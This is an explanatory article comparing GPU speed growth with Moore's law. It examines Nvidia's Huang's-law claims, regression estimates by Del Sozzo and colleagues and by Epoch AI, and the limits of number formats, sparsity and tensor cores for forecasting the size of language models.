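# GPU performance growth, Moore's law and the size of future language models

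## Moore's law, chip speed and model size: what is being compared

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits, and for several decades chips with more of them were also much faster. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers first sold GPUs for drawing video-game images, and AI companies now use them to train and run language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

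Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, claims that its chips improve faster than Moore's law, a claim known as Huang's law after the company's chief executive. Forecasters have reasoned from it that if GPUs speed up at a known rate, it should be possible to estimate how much calculation a developer can afford in, say, 2030, and therefore how large a language model the developer can train. This reasoning goes from transistors to chip speed, then to the total calculation in a training run, and then to the size of the model. These quantities grow at different rates, so a forecast goes wrong if it applies one quantity's rate to another.

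### What Moore counted

Moore's law was originally about the cost of each component on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and past some point the wasted chips cost more than spreading the cost saves. Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He noted that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He had five data points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

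The forecast held up well. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source. By the annual doubling rule, components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to circuit and device "cleverness", which largely meant wasting less of the surface on gaps and connections. He thought cleverness could contribute only perhaps another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow by the end of the decade to about a doubling every two years.

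Both papers count the components on a chip, and neither predicts that chip speed will double. The 1965 paper ties the count to the lowest cost per component, a condition that many later versions drop. Even the 1975 chart plots a slightly different quantity, the component counts of complex circuits by their year of introduction. Halfhill, writing in the trade journal Microprocessor Report in 2004, complained that Moore and others had repeatedly changed the definition to fit the data.

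The best-known version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, came from Moore's Intel colleague David House and described chip performance. House reasoned that if the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years and the transistors also got faster, performance should double in less than two years. Moore disowned the figure, saying "I never said 18 months" in a 1997 interview (Scientific American, *Gordon E. Moore*). Technical work still uses it, often for transistor counts. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019), for example, gives 18 months as Moore's prediction for the number of transistors on a chip.

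### How speed came apart from transistor counts

House's step from count to speed depended on a second regularity, Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same proportion. A transistor shrunk to 0.7 of its former size, about one generation of manufacturing, covers 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its former area, so twice as many fit. It also switches about 1.4 times as fast. The power that a switching transistor draws is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), *V* the voltage and *f* the switching frequency. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their former values, so the power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Because power and area both halved, each generation brought twice as many transistors and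 a faster clock with no more heat per square millimetre.

Dennard scaling stopped working around 2004 or 2005. Transistors become unreliable below a certain voltage, and small ones leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage with each shrink. At a constant voltage, raising the clock speed by a factor of 1.4 with each shrink, as before, doubles the heat per square millimetre. Even if the clock speed stays the same, the heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of about 1.4.

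Clock speeds rose from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002 (Thompson 2020, conference slides), then stalled. At the same rate of growth, a chip would have reached about 270 GHz by 2018, but the actual 2018 chip had six cores running at 4 GHz.

Those six cores were the industry's way around the problem. Transistor counts were still growing in line with Moore's law, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip instead of building one faster processor. Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be split among them. If a tenth of a task has to run in sequence, adding cores can make the whole task at most ten times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

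### How far the CPU has slowed

The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's ordinary programs, shows the result most clearly. Some sources give its growth in per cent a year and others as a doubling time. For a steady annual growth rate *g*, the doubling time *T* in years is

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

and, going the other way, *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1. Over *n* years the quantity multiplies by 2^(*n*/*T*). It is worth doing the conversion, because people often do it by eye and get it wrong. Ignore Previous Directions' *hardware has changed* (2025), a technology newsletter, traces AMD's main line of server CPUs from 32 cores in 2017 to 128 in 2024 and describes this as doubling every two years. A fourfold rise in seven years is a doubling every three and a half.

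*The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), by Jeffrey Dean of Google, is probably the account of the slowdown that AI researchers know best. Drawing on the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, Dean wrote that CPU performance doubled every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 and every 2 years from 2003 to 2010, and was expected to double only every 20 years after that.

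Two of those three figures need correcting. The lecture slides *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1* reproduce a growth chart from the sixth edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, based on SPEC, a standard set of test programs. The chart gives growth of 23% a year for 2003 to 2011, which means a doubling every 3.3 years, not every 2. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) supports the slower figure. Its independent analysis of published SPEC results found growth of about 21% a year after 2004 for programs running on a single core.

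The 20-year doubling time for CPU performance is out of date, so it is the wrong baseline for comparisons with GPUs. It corresponds to growth of 3.5% a year since 2015, and only a few years of data supported it when the sixth edition of *Computer Architecture* appeared. The seventh edition (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025) has a chart that runs to 2022. Its opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), puts growth since 2015 at 9% a year, a doubling every 8 years. That is still far below the 52% a year of 1986 to 2003.

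Growth in CPU performance per dollar slowed similarly. By Thompson's figures, it was 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, 29% from 2004 to 2008 and 8% from 2008 to 2013.

There is less evidence for 2025. Slashdot's *PassMark Sees the First Yearly Drop In Average CPU Performance* (2025) reports that the average laptop CPU scored 3.4% lower than the year before in PassMark's tests, and the average desktop CPU 0.5% lower. PassMark collects these results from users' own machines. The averages therefore depend on whose computers were tested, and they cover only part of the year, so they are poor evidence about the fastest chips on sale.

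Growth in transistor counts has slowed too, though much less. In 2010, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the newest Intel microprocessor had 1.17 billion transistors, and at the pace of Moore's law the count would have reached about 106 billion by 2022. Apple's M2 chip of that year had 20 billion, about a fifth of that. Growing from 1.17 to 20 billion in about twelve years means doubling roughly every three years. The M2 is a laptop chip, however, and the shortfall depends a good deal on which chip one picks.

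Sun and colleagues collected data on 4,031 CPUs and GPUs released since 2000 and found that transistor counts per chip were still rising exponentially in 2019. Part of the rise came from making the largest GPUs physically bigger, because smaller transistors alone could not keep up with Moore's law. The number of transistors per chip can therefore grow faster than the number per square millimetre.

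It seems clear that density growth, at least, is slowing. Hennessy (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between manufacturing generations is lengthening. About a decade ago, the industry discontinued the joint planning document that had set its pace for 25 years, because the targets had become too hard to meet.

### Why GPUs escaped, and what they calculate

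GPUs are subject to the same physical limits, but they have done better because their work is different. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that it learns from data. The size of a model is usually given as its parameter count. At each step the network multiplies a list of numbers by parameters and adds up the products, and it does this for thousands of such sums at once. This is matrix multiplication, where a matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the result is a separate sum that doesn't have to wait for any other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can keep them all busy, and Amdahl's law limits the speedup very little.

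A CPU must also handle other kinds of work, so it devotes much of its circuitry to predicting which instruction a program will need next, starting on it early and keeping recently used data close at hand. Matrix multiplication needs little of this circuitry, as Dean pointed out, so a chip designer can use the space for arithmetic units instead. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip designed this way for running neural networks, had 65,536 units for multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers. Dean reported that it ran on average 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of its day. The gap was smaller among chips on general sale. Sun and colleagues found that a CPU typically had about a tenth of a GPU's theoretical speed, although one large Intel server CPU exceeded half the speed of the most powerful GPU in their data.

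The unit of work in these comparisons is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is easy to confuse with FLOP, but it measures speed, the number of these operations a chip does each second. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day (86,400 seconds) would do about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and a variant called bfloat16 use 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Fewer bits mean less precision, which neural networks tolerate well, and far less circuitry. According to Dean, the core of a multiplier needs (*M* + 1)² small adding circuits, where *M* is the number of bits the format keeps for a number's digits. *M* is 23 for FP32, 10 for FP16 and 7 for bfloat16, so the multipliers need 576,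 121 and 64 adding circuits. Moving from FP32 to bfloat16 can therefore shrink that part of the circuit by a factor of nine and make room for more multipliers, so that about the same number of transistors yields many more FLOP/s. A growth rate that compares an old chip in FP32 with a new one in FP8 combines the gain from the smaller format with all the other gains.

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter the token passes through. Training means showing the model many tokens and adjusting its parameters after each batch so that it predicts the next token better. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in FLOP. It grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so a developer with twice the compute can choose a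 larger model, more text or some of each. Researchers have measured which split works best and call the resulting formulas scaling laws.

"Size" is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. In 2019, Dean sketched large "sparsely activated" models of this kind as a promising direction. If such a model has a trillion parameters and each token passes through 50 billion of them, the arithmetic per token is about that of an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model, but the memory has to hold the full trillion. A forecast of parameter counts therefore has to specify total or active parameters, which differ by a factor of 20 in this example.

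### Three baselines

A claim that GPUs beat Moore's law can have at least three different yardsticks behind it.

| Baseline | Doubling time | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, as Moore put it in 1975 | 2 years | 41% | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| The popular 18-month version | 1.5 years | 59% | 10 times | about 100 times |
| Actual CPU performance since 2015 | 8 years | 9% | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |

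The two versions of Moore's law differ by almost a factor of two after five years and by more than three after ten. Suppose the speed of a GPU line rises eightfold in five years, or 52% a year. It would beat Moore's law if the law means that transistor counts double every two years, which gives a 5.7-fold rise, but fall short if it means doubling every 18 months, which gives a tenfold rise. The GPU line would also have improved far more than recent CPUs, which gained about 1.5 times, but only at the same yearly rate as ordinary CPUs from 1986 to 2003.

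Only the first of the three rows matches what Moore wrote in 1975, and from here on "Moore's law" means that version unless stated otherwise. It describes transistor counts, while Huang's law is a claim about speed.

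## Measuring how fast GPUs improve

In the mildest version of Huang's law, GPU performance on AI work more than doubles every two years, which requires growth of just over 41% a year. Nvidia cites gains of 90% to 138% a year in support of the law, while outside researchers have measured 20% to 73%. These figures cover many of the same chips. They differ mainly because people chose to count different things, and some of those choices determine whether even the mildest version is true.

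### Nvidia's claims as doubling times

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, first spoke of a "new law" at a company conference in 2018. According to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, he said that Nvidia's GPUs had sped up molecular dynamics simulations, which model the movement of atoms, 25 times in five years, while Moore's law gave ten times in five years. A gain of *G* over *n* years means a doubling time of *n* × ln 2 / ln *G*, so 25 times in five years is a doubling every 1.08 years. Ten times in five years matches the popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months. That is a stricter standard than Moore's own two-year version, which gives 5.7 times in five years. Huang's example did not involve AI, however.

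Journalists supplied the name and the link to AI. Christopher Mims wrote in the Wall Street Journal in 2020 that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years". He quoted evidence of much faster growth from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who told him that the chips had become 317 times faster at an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020, a doubling every 0.9 years.

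In a 2023 talk, Dally claimed that the performance of a single GPU on inference, which means running a model that has already been trained, had improved 1,000 times in ten years. Under Moore's law as Merritt describes it in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the talk, performance should double every two years, which would make it 32 times higher after a decade. This baseline applies Moore's two-year period to speed instead of transistor counts.

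The Chip Letter spreads the 1,000-fold increase over eleven years instead of Dally's ten, which lowers the growth rate from 100% a year to 87%. According to HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs*, the first chip is the K20X and the last is the H100. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a table of AI chips, dates the K20X to November 2012 and the H100 to September 2022, so Dally's ten years seems right.

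At the Computex trade fair in 2024, Nvidia claimed a 1,000-fold gain in GPU performance over eight years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces this figure to a comparison of the P100 from 2016 with the B200 from 2024. The paper gives no Moore's law figure for comparison, but doubling every two years would have produced a 16-fold gain over the same period. Dally has since raised the claim to 5,000-fold over 12 years, according to a summary of a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

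| Claim | Gain | Doubling time | Growth per year | Two-year doubling over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2018 | 25 times in 5 years | 1.08 years | 90% | 5.7 times |
| Dally, 2020 | 317 times in 7.5 years | 0.90 years | 115% | 13 times |
| Dally, 2023 | 1,000 times in 10 years | 1.00 years | 100% | 32 times |
| Computex, 2024 | 1,000 times in 8 years | 0.80 years | about 138% | 16 times |
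| Dally, 2026 | 5,000 times in 12 years | 0.98 years | 103% | 64 times |

### The choices behind a growth rate

An analyst must first decide which chips to include. Del Sozzo and colleagues, of MIT's FutureTech group, used only Nvidia's datacentre GPUs, the expensive models that go into servers. They reasoned that Nvidia has more than 90% of the datacentre market and that new features usually appear in the most expensive chips. Epoch AI's data cover about 170 devices, including gaming cards and chips from AMD, Google, Huawei and others. A broad collection better represents the whole industry, but it gives a card that hardly anyone used for AI the same weight as one that filled entire datacentres. Looking only at Nvidia, however, misses the progress of rivals that have been catching up. AMD's best datacentre chip had about a fifth of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's in 2017, but was 1.12 times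 as fast by 2025.

The measured trend also depends on whether it follows each year's fastest chip or the average of all chips. The fastest chip better reflects what a well-funded developer can buy. An average includes cheaper cards such as the L4, which came out half a year after the H100 and is about an eighth as fast.

Measured speed per chip also depends on what counts as one chip. The B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon, joined so closely that software treats them as a single GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues count it as one chip. Counting each piece separately would halve the speed per chip.

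A GPU's speed also depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so switching from FP16 to FP4 alone makes a GPU four times as fast. One exception is Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, which is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

Since 2020, Nvidia's datacentre chips have also had a sparse peak speed, which is twice the dense peak. The chip reaches it by skipping zeros, but only if at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. Not every model can meet that condition without losing accuracy, so the dense peak is the safer basis for a forecast.

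The published trends perhaps depend most on how analysts treat tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step. They first appeared in 2017 in Nvidia's V100, where each could do 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, while an ordinary core does one. The A100, from 2020, reaches 78 TFLOPS (trillion FLOP/s) in FP16 on its ordinary cores and 310 on its tensor cores. An analyst can pool the two by taking the faster figure for each chip, or treat them as separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool them because the two kinds of core compete for the same space on the chip.

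The measured growth rate also depends on the years covered. If a series begins just before tensor cores arrived in 2017, the single jump in performance they brought looks like years of fast growth.

### Fitting a trend to 102 chips

Nvidia's claims all compare just a few chips, so the results depend heavily on which ones Nvidia picked. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a trend to 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. The oldest, the Tesla C870, ran at 0.35 TFLOPS, and the fastest reach 2,250 TFLOPS in dense FP16.

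They assumed that speed *Y* grows exponentially with time *t*, measured in years:

*Y* = *α* e^(*βt*)

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

ln *Y* = ln *α* + *βt*

A standard regression then finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The line's slope, *β*, gives an annual growth rate of e^*β* − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2 / *β*. For FP16 the slope is about 0.484, which means growth of 62.3% a year and a doubling every 1.43 years.

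Del Sozzo and colleagues ran the same calculation for several formats. They also ran it on a subset of 18 chips, the top performer of each year, judged by average peak speed across FP16, FP32 and FP64. Scientific simulations often need FP64, the 64-bit format. The table gives annual growth, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Format | All chips, dense | All chips, sparse | Best chip of each year, dense |
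|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62.3% (1.43 years) | 73% (1.27 years) | 68.7% (1.32 years) |
| FP32 | 51.4% (1.67 years) | 61% (1.46 years) | about 58% (1.5 years) |
| FP64, chips with many 64-bit cores | 40.1% (2.05 years) | none | 41.2% (2.0 years) |
| FP64, chips with few 64-bit cores | 20.1% (3.79 years) | none | none |

GPUs have beaten the two-year version of Moore's law by a wide margin in FP16 and FP32, but in FP64 they have at best kept pace with it. Their FP64 speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, because Nvidia now gives the chip space to the smaller formats that AI uses. A climate scientist who needs FP64 would therefore see much slower progress from the same line of chips than an AI developer would.

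Del Sozzo and colleagues also calculated 90% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the growth rate is given the scatter of the points. These intervals can be estimated roughly from the sample sizes and R² values they publish. R², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, is 0.91 for all chips in FP16 and 0.98 for the best ones. With ordinary standard errors, the interval for FP16 is about 58% to 66% a year for all chips and about 63% to 74% for the best chip of each year. The paper uses robust standard errors, which allow for uneven scatter, so its own intervals will differ somewhat. Since the two ranges overlap, the evidence that the best chips improved faster than the rest is fairly weak.

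Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Many of the 102 GPUs are variants of the same chip, with more memory or a different casing, so the dataset contains less information than 102 separate designs would. Some of the newest data points are also the least certain, because Nvidia has published less detail about its recent Blackwell chips than about earlier generations, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to work out some of the values themselves.

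The formats also aren't fully consistent over time. Nvidia's datacentre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the FP16 series uses FP32 speed for older chips. This fairly reflects the speed users could get, since those chips had to do 16-bit work on 32-bit circuits, but it means the FP16 trend includes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. The FP32 trend has a similar step in 2020, when the series switches to tensor cores running TF32, which uses only 19 bits despite its name.

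Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the FP16 performance of the best GPUs has grown by 68.7% a year, slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. The Intel figure is an average for all desktop chips, so the fairer comparison is with the 62.3% for all GPUs, which makes the gap wider. Intel's processors improved at that rate for only a few years.

### Why Epoch AI finds 36% a year

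Epoch AI puts growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year, a doubling every 2.3 years. Over ten years, that rate would make chips about 22 times as fast, while 62.3% a year would make them about 127 times as fast. Growth of 36% also falls short of the 41% a year that even the mildest version of Huang's law requires, while 62.3% exceeds it.

Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap to Epoch AI including many more kinds of device and tracking ordinary and tensor speeds separately. The second reason seems to matter more. Epoch AI's table lists the H100 at 130 TFLOPS in the FP16 series and 990 in the tensor series, so a trend based on the FP16 series misses most of the chip's speed on neural networks.

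A quick calculation using only Nvidia's datacentre chips, without their tensor cores, gives almost exactly the same growth rate as Epoch AI's, which also covers gaming cards and other makers' chips. The C870 ran at 0.35 TFLOPS in FP32 in 2007, and Epoch AI lists Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 generation that includes the B300, at 80 TFLOPS. That is growth of about 35% a year.

Other estimates that leave out tensor cores are similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling time of 2.3 years for FP32 from 45 chips, with an interval of 2.1 to 2.6 years. An older study by Su and colleagues, cited in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found 2.4 years for 2006 to 2017. The lowest estimate that Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss is growth of 23% a year, by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who mixed mobile, desktop and datacentre GPUs and also left out tensor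 cores.

The last few points in Epoch AI's FP16 series, however, look like tensor-core speeds. Epoch AI lists the B200 at 2,200 TFLOPS in both this series and the tensor-core series, although the two values for the H100 differ by a factor of more than seven. This may help explain why the estimate has risen from the 32% a year given in an earlier edition, which The Chip Letter quotes.

The pooled figure better describes past GPU progress for language models, because most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which tensor cores are built to do. It is a less reliable guide to future progress, because part of the 62.3% comes from the one-time introduction of those cores.

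### A worked example: from the P100 to the B200

Undoing the choices behind the Computex claim one at a time shows how much they matter. Nvidia compared the P100's 19 TFLOPS in FP16 with the B200's 20,000 TFLOPS in sparse FP4, a ratio of 1,053.

Removing sparsity halves the B200's figure to 10,000 TFLOPS. Converting from FP4 to FP16 doubles the number of bits twice, which divides the speed by four and leaves 2,500 TFLOPS. Both chips' figures are now for dense FP16, and the gain is 2,500 / 19, or about 132 times.

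| Comparison | P100, 2016 (TFLOPS) | B200, 2024 (TFLOPS) | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's version: dense FP16 to sparse FP4 | 19 | 20,000 | 1,053 times | 0.80 years |
| Dense FP16 to dense FP4 | 19 | 10,000 | 526 times | 0.89 years |
| Dense FP16 on both | 19 | 2,500 | 132 times | 1.14 years |
| FP32 on both, without tensor cores | 11 | 62 | about 6 times | 3.2 years |
| Moore's law, two-year doubling | | | 16 times | 2 years |

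The corrected gain is an eighth of the advertised one, but still about eight times what Moore's law would have given. The FP32 row, which uses Epoch AI's figures, shows about two and a half doublings in the speed of the chips' ordinary cores over the same eight years, compared with four under Moore's law.

The 132-fold gain is slightly high. Epoch AI lists the B200 at 2,200 TFLOPS and the version in Nvidia's GB200 systems at 2,500. It also lists a faster model of the P100 at 21 TFLOPS. Using 2,200 and 21 reduces the gain to 105 times, or about 80% a year. Counting the B200's two pieces of silicon separately would halve the gain to about 52 times.

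The starting point affects the result even more. The P100 was the last of Nvidia's top datacentre chips without tensor cores. Its successor, the V100, came out 14 months later and reached 120 TFLOPS. Dense 16-bit speed grew 18-fold from the V100 to the B200, which is 54% a year, or a doubling every 1.6 years. That is still faster than Moore's law, but no longer by a wide margin.

More recent chips suggest a slower pace again. From the H100 in September 2022 to Blackwell Ultra in August 2025, dense 16-bit speed rose from 990 to 2,500 TFLOPS, a doubling every 2.2 years. Two chips are weak evidence of a slowdown, and this comparison ignores the FP4 hardware that Nvidia added after the H100. But a forecaster who expects 16-bit speed to keep doubling every 1.43 years is assuming faster growth than there was between these two chips.

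### Is Huang's law a law?

The journalist Joel Hruska argued in 2020 that Huang's law does not exist. According to The Chip Letter, he gave three reasons. The first was that GPUs could not have improved so quickly without the smaller transistors that Moore's law describes, so Huang's law does not exist independently of Moore's law. The second was that there were at most eight years of data, too few to declare a law. The third was that chipmakers had been making the easiest improvements first and would eventually run out of them. Hruska proposed waiting until 2030 to see whether the trend still held.

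The independence objection is weaker than it looks, because Dally attributes only a factor of 2.5 in the 1,000-fold gain to better manufacturing. Even if that figure is too low, most of the gain must come from other sources. The objection that there is too little data is also weaker now that the record for datacentre GPUs covers 18 years. The Chip Letter accepts the objection about easy improvements and proposes a weaker law, that AI hardware will improve faster than Moore's law but by a shrinking margin.

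Del Sozzo and colleagues object mainly to how the growth rate is calculated. Nvidia's Computex version uses the peak speeds of only five GPUs or chip generations and switches to number formats with fewer bits over time. They consider this questionable as a description of past growth and plainly wrong as a forecast, because the number of bits cannot keep falling. Nvidia's growth rate of 138% a year is 65 percentage points above the highest rate they found, which was 73% for sparse FP16.

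Nvidia has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. If a model gives equally good answers in a smaller format, its user gets them faster, and a comparison fixed at FP16 leaves out that improvement. This argument is strongest for inference, the subject of Dally's claim of 1,000 times. It is much less convincing for training, where developers can't assume that the smallest available format will be adequate.

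Dally also expects the trend to continue. According to Merritt, Dally sees room for even simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better memory and communication circuits. He presents Huang's law as a product of engineering effort that requires new ideas for each generation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* remarks that human ingenuity seems a somewhat unpredictable basis for a law. The same is true of Moore's law, which the industry kept going for decades partly by planning around it.

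The mild version of Huang's law therefore holds for Nvidia's datacentre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 if speed is measured in FP16 or FP32 and includes tensor cores. The stronger claim, that speed doubles every year, holds only if newer GPUs can be measured in lower-precision number formats than older ones.

### Peak speed and measured speed

Almost all of these figures are peak speeds, the speeds a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were constantly busy. Nvidia calculates them at the boost clock, a high clock speed that the chip can hold only briefly before it draws too much power and overheats. Real programs also spend time waiting for data, because memory has sped up more slowly than arithmetic.

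Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak speeds because no set of AI tests covers the whole period. MLPerf, the industry's standard suite of such tests, only began in 2018. It times complete systems on set tasks, so part of the gain between rounds can come from better software on the same chips.

An example Huang gave in 2018 allows a rough comparison of peak and measured speed. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, originally took six days to train on two GTX 580 gaming cards. Huang said that a DGX-2, a server with 16 V100s, could train it in 18 minutes, which is 480 times as fast. By Epoch AI's figures, combined peak speed rose 600-fold, from 3.2 TFLOPS for the two gaming cards to about 1,920 for the 16 V100s. The measured gain was thus about four-fifths of the gain in peak speed. The hardware alone probably did worse than that, because Nvidia picked the example and better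 software must have helped.

The ratio of measured to peak speed affects a growth rate only if the ratio changes. If training runs always achieved 40% of peak, measured speed would grow exactly as fast as peak speed. If the share fell from 50% to 40% over ten years while peak speed grew 62.3% a year, measured speed would grow about 59% a year. This correction is much smaller than the one for number formats or tensor cores.

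## Where the gains came from and which can be repeated

A past growth rate can continue only if its causes can recur. Dally claimed a 1,000-fold gain in ten years and broke it down by cause. Merritt gives the factors, which multiply to 1,000, as 16 for simpler number formats, 12.5 for more complex instructions, 2.5 for better manufacturing and 2 for sparsity.

| Cause | Factor | Doublings | Growth per year over ten years |
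|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 4.0 | 32% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 1.3 | 10% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | 7% |
| All together | 1,000 | 10.0 | 100% |

By Nvidia's own accounting, improvements in instructions and manufacturing together gave a factor of 31, almost exactly the 32 that a doubling every two years would produce. The other factor of 32, all of the gain beyond Moore's law, came from less precise number formats and from using sparsity to skip zeros.

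### How each factor works

The factor of 16 for number formats is probably the square of a fourfold reduction in bits. The oldest chip in Dally's comparison worked with 32-bit numbers and the newest can use 8-bit ones, and Dean pointed out that the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Switching from 32 to 8 bits on a finished chip would gain only a factor of about four.

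The gain from complex instructions comes from cutting overhead. Before an ordinary GPU core can multiply two numbers and add a third, the chip has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the three numbers from storage. For a small multiplication, these preparations can use more energy than the arithmetic. A tensor core spreads them over many multiplications. The first version, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, took two 4 × 4 grids of 16-bit numbers, *A* and *B*, multiplied them and added a third grid, *C*. The top left entry of the result is

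*a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₁ + *a*₁₃*b*₃₁ + *a*₁₄*b*₄₁ + *c*₁₁

which takes four multiplications and four additions. The result has 16 entries, so the whole operation takes 64 of each, and the tensor core did them all in one clock cycle. An ordinary core would need 64 cycles and read 3 × 64 = 192 numbers, while the tensor core reads only 48, because it uses each entry of *A* and *B* in four different sums.

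Later tensor cores handle larger grids. Multiplying two *n* × *n* grids takes *n*³ multiplications but only about 3*n*² input numbers, so the overhead per multiplication keeps falling as *n* grows. But Dally's description suggests that little overhead is left to remove. He said that complex instructions can make GPUs "as efficient as dedicated accelerators", meaning chips built for a single task. If that is true, reducing overhead further can't produce another 12.5-fold gain.

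Sparsity has similar limits. Nvidia's chips already skip two of every four numbers. Doubling the speed again this way would require three of every four to be zero, and a model would have to stay accurate with the remaining quarter.

Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing is surprisingly small. Over the decade, Nvidia moved from a process labelled 28 nanometres to one labelled 5. If those labels were real lengths, about 31 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. But the labels no longer correspond to any particular length on the chip, and since the end of Dennard scaling, extra transistors have also brought extra heat. The 2.5 probably still understates manufacturing's contribution, because without smaller transistors there would have been much less room for tensor cores.

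### Transistor counts and speed per transistor

We can check Dally's account against transistor counts, which don't depend on how he divided the credit. The P100 of 2016 had about 15.3 billion transistors. Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 of 2024, has 208 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026). That is 13.6 times as many in eight years, or a doubling every 2.1 years, close to the two years of Moore's law.

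Dense 16-bit speed rose by a factor of 105 to 132 over the same period. Transistor count rose by a factor of 13.6, so speed per transistor rose eightfold to tenfold, which Moore's law can't explain. Most of that rise came in one step, when the V100 introduced tensor cores and was about six times as fast as the P100.

Without such a step, FP16 speed per transistor has risen little, if at all, in the newest chips. Rubin, which followed Blackwell in 2026, has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell. Nvidia lists its FP16 speed as 4,000 TFLOPS, apparently a dense figure, and that is 1.6 to 1.8 times the B200's speed.

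Rubin improved much more in FP8 and FP4 than in FP16. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the GPU rental company CUDO Compute, puts dense FP8 speed at 17,500 TFLOPS, up from 5,000 for the B200, and dense FP4 speed at 35,000, up from 10,000, both gains of 3.5 times. The B200 is about twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, as expected, but Rubin is more than four times as fast. Nvidia evidently devoted far more of the new chip to small formats.

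Nvidia made a similar trade within the Blackwell generation, at the expense of 64-bit arithmetic. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* lists FP64 speed as 37 TFLOPS for the B200 and 1.25 for the B300, while FP4 speed rose from 10,000 to 14,000. Nvidia can gain AI performance this way only while its chips have other circuitry to give up. Rubin partly reversed the trade, with 33 TFLOPS in FP64.

### How few bits a model can train with

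Shrinking each number from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings. Only two more are possible, and the second would leave a single bit. A 4-bit format can represent at most 16 different values, and a 2-bit format at most four. The gains from smaller number formats, the largest of Dally's factors, therefore have a limit, and the newest chips are already close to it.

Low precision is useful for training only if the model still learns well. Training adds many small corrections to the parameters, and a low-precision format can round them away. Developers therefore keep a more precise copy of the parameters and use the low-precision format mainly for matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation.

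The Chinese company DeepSeek has already used FP8 successfully for most of the training of V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. In earlier, smaller trial runs, the prediction error with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the error with a 16-bit format.

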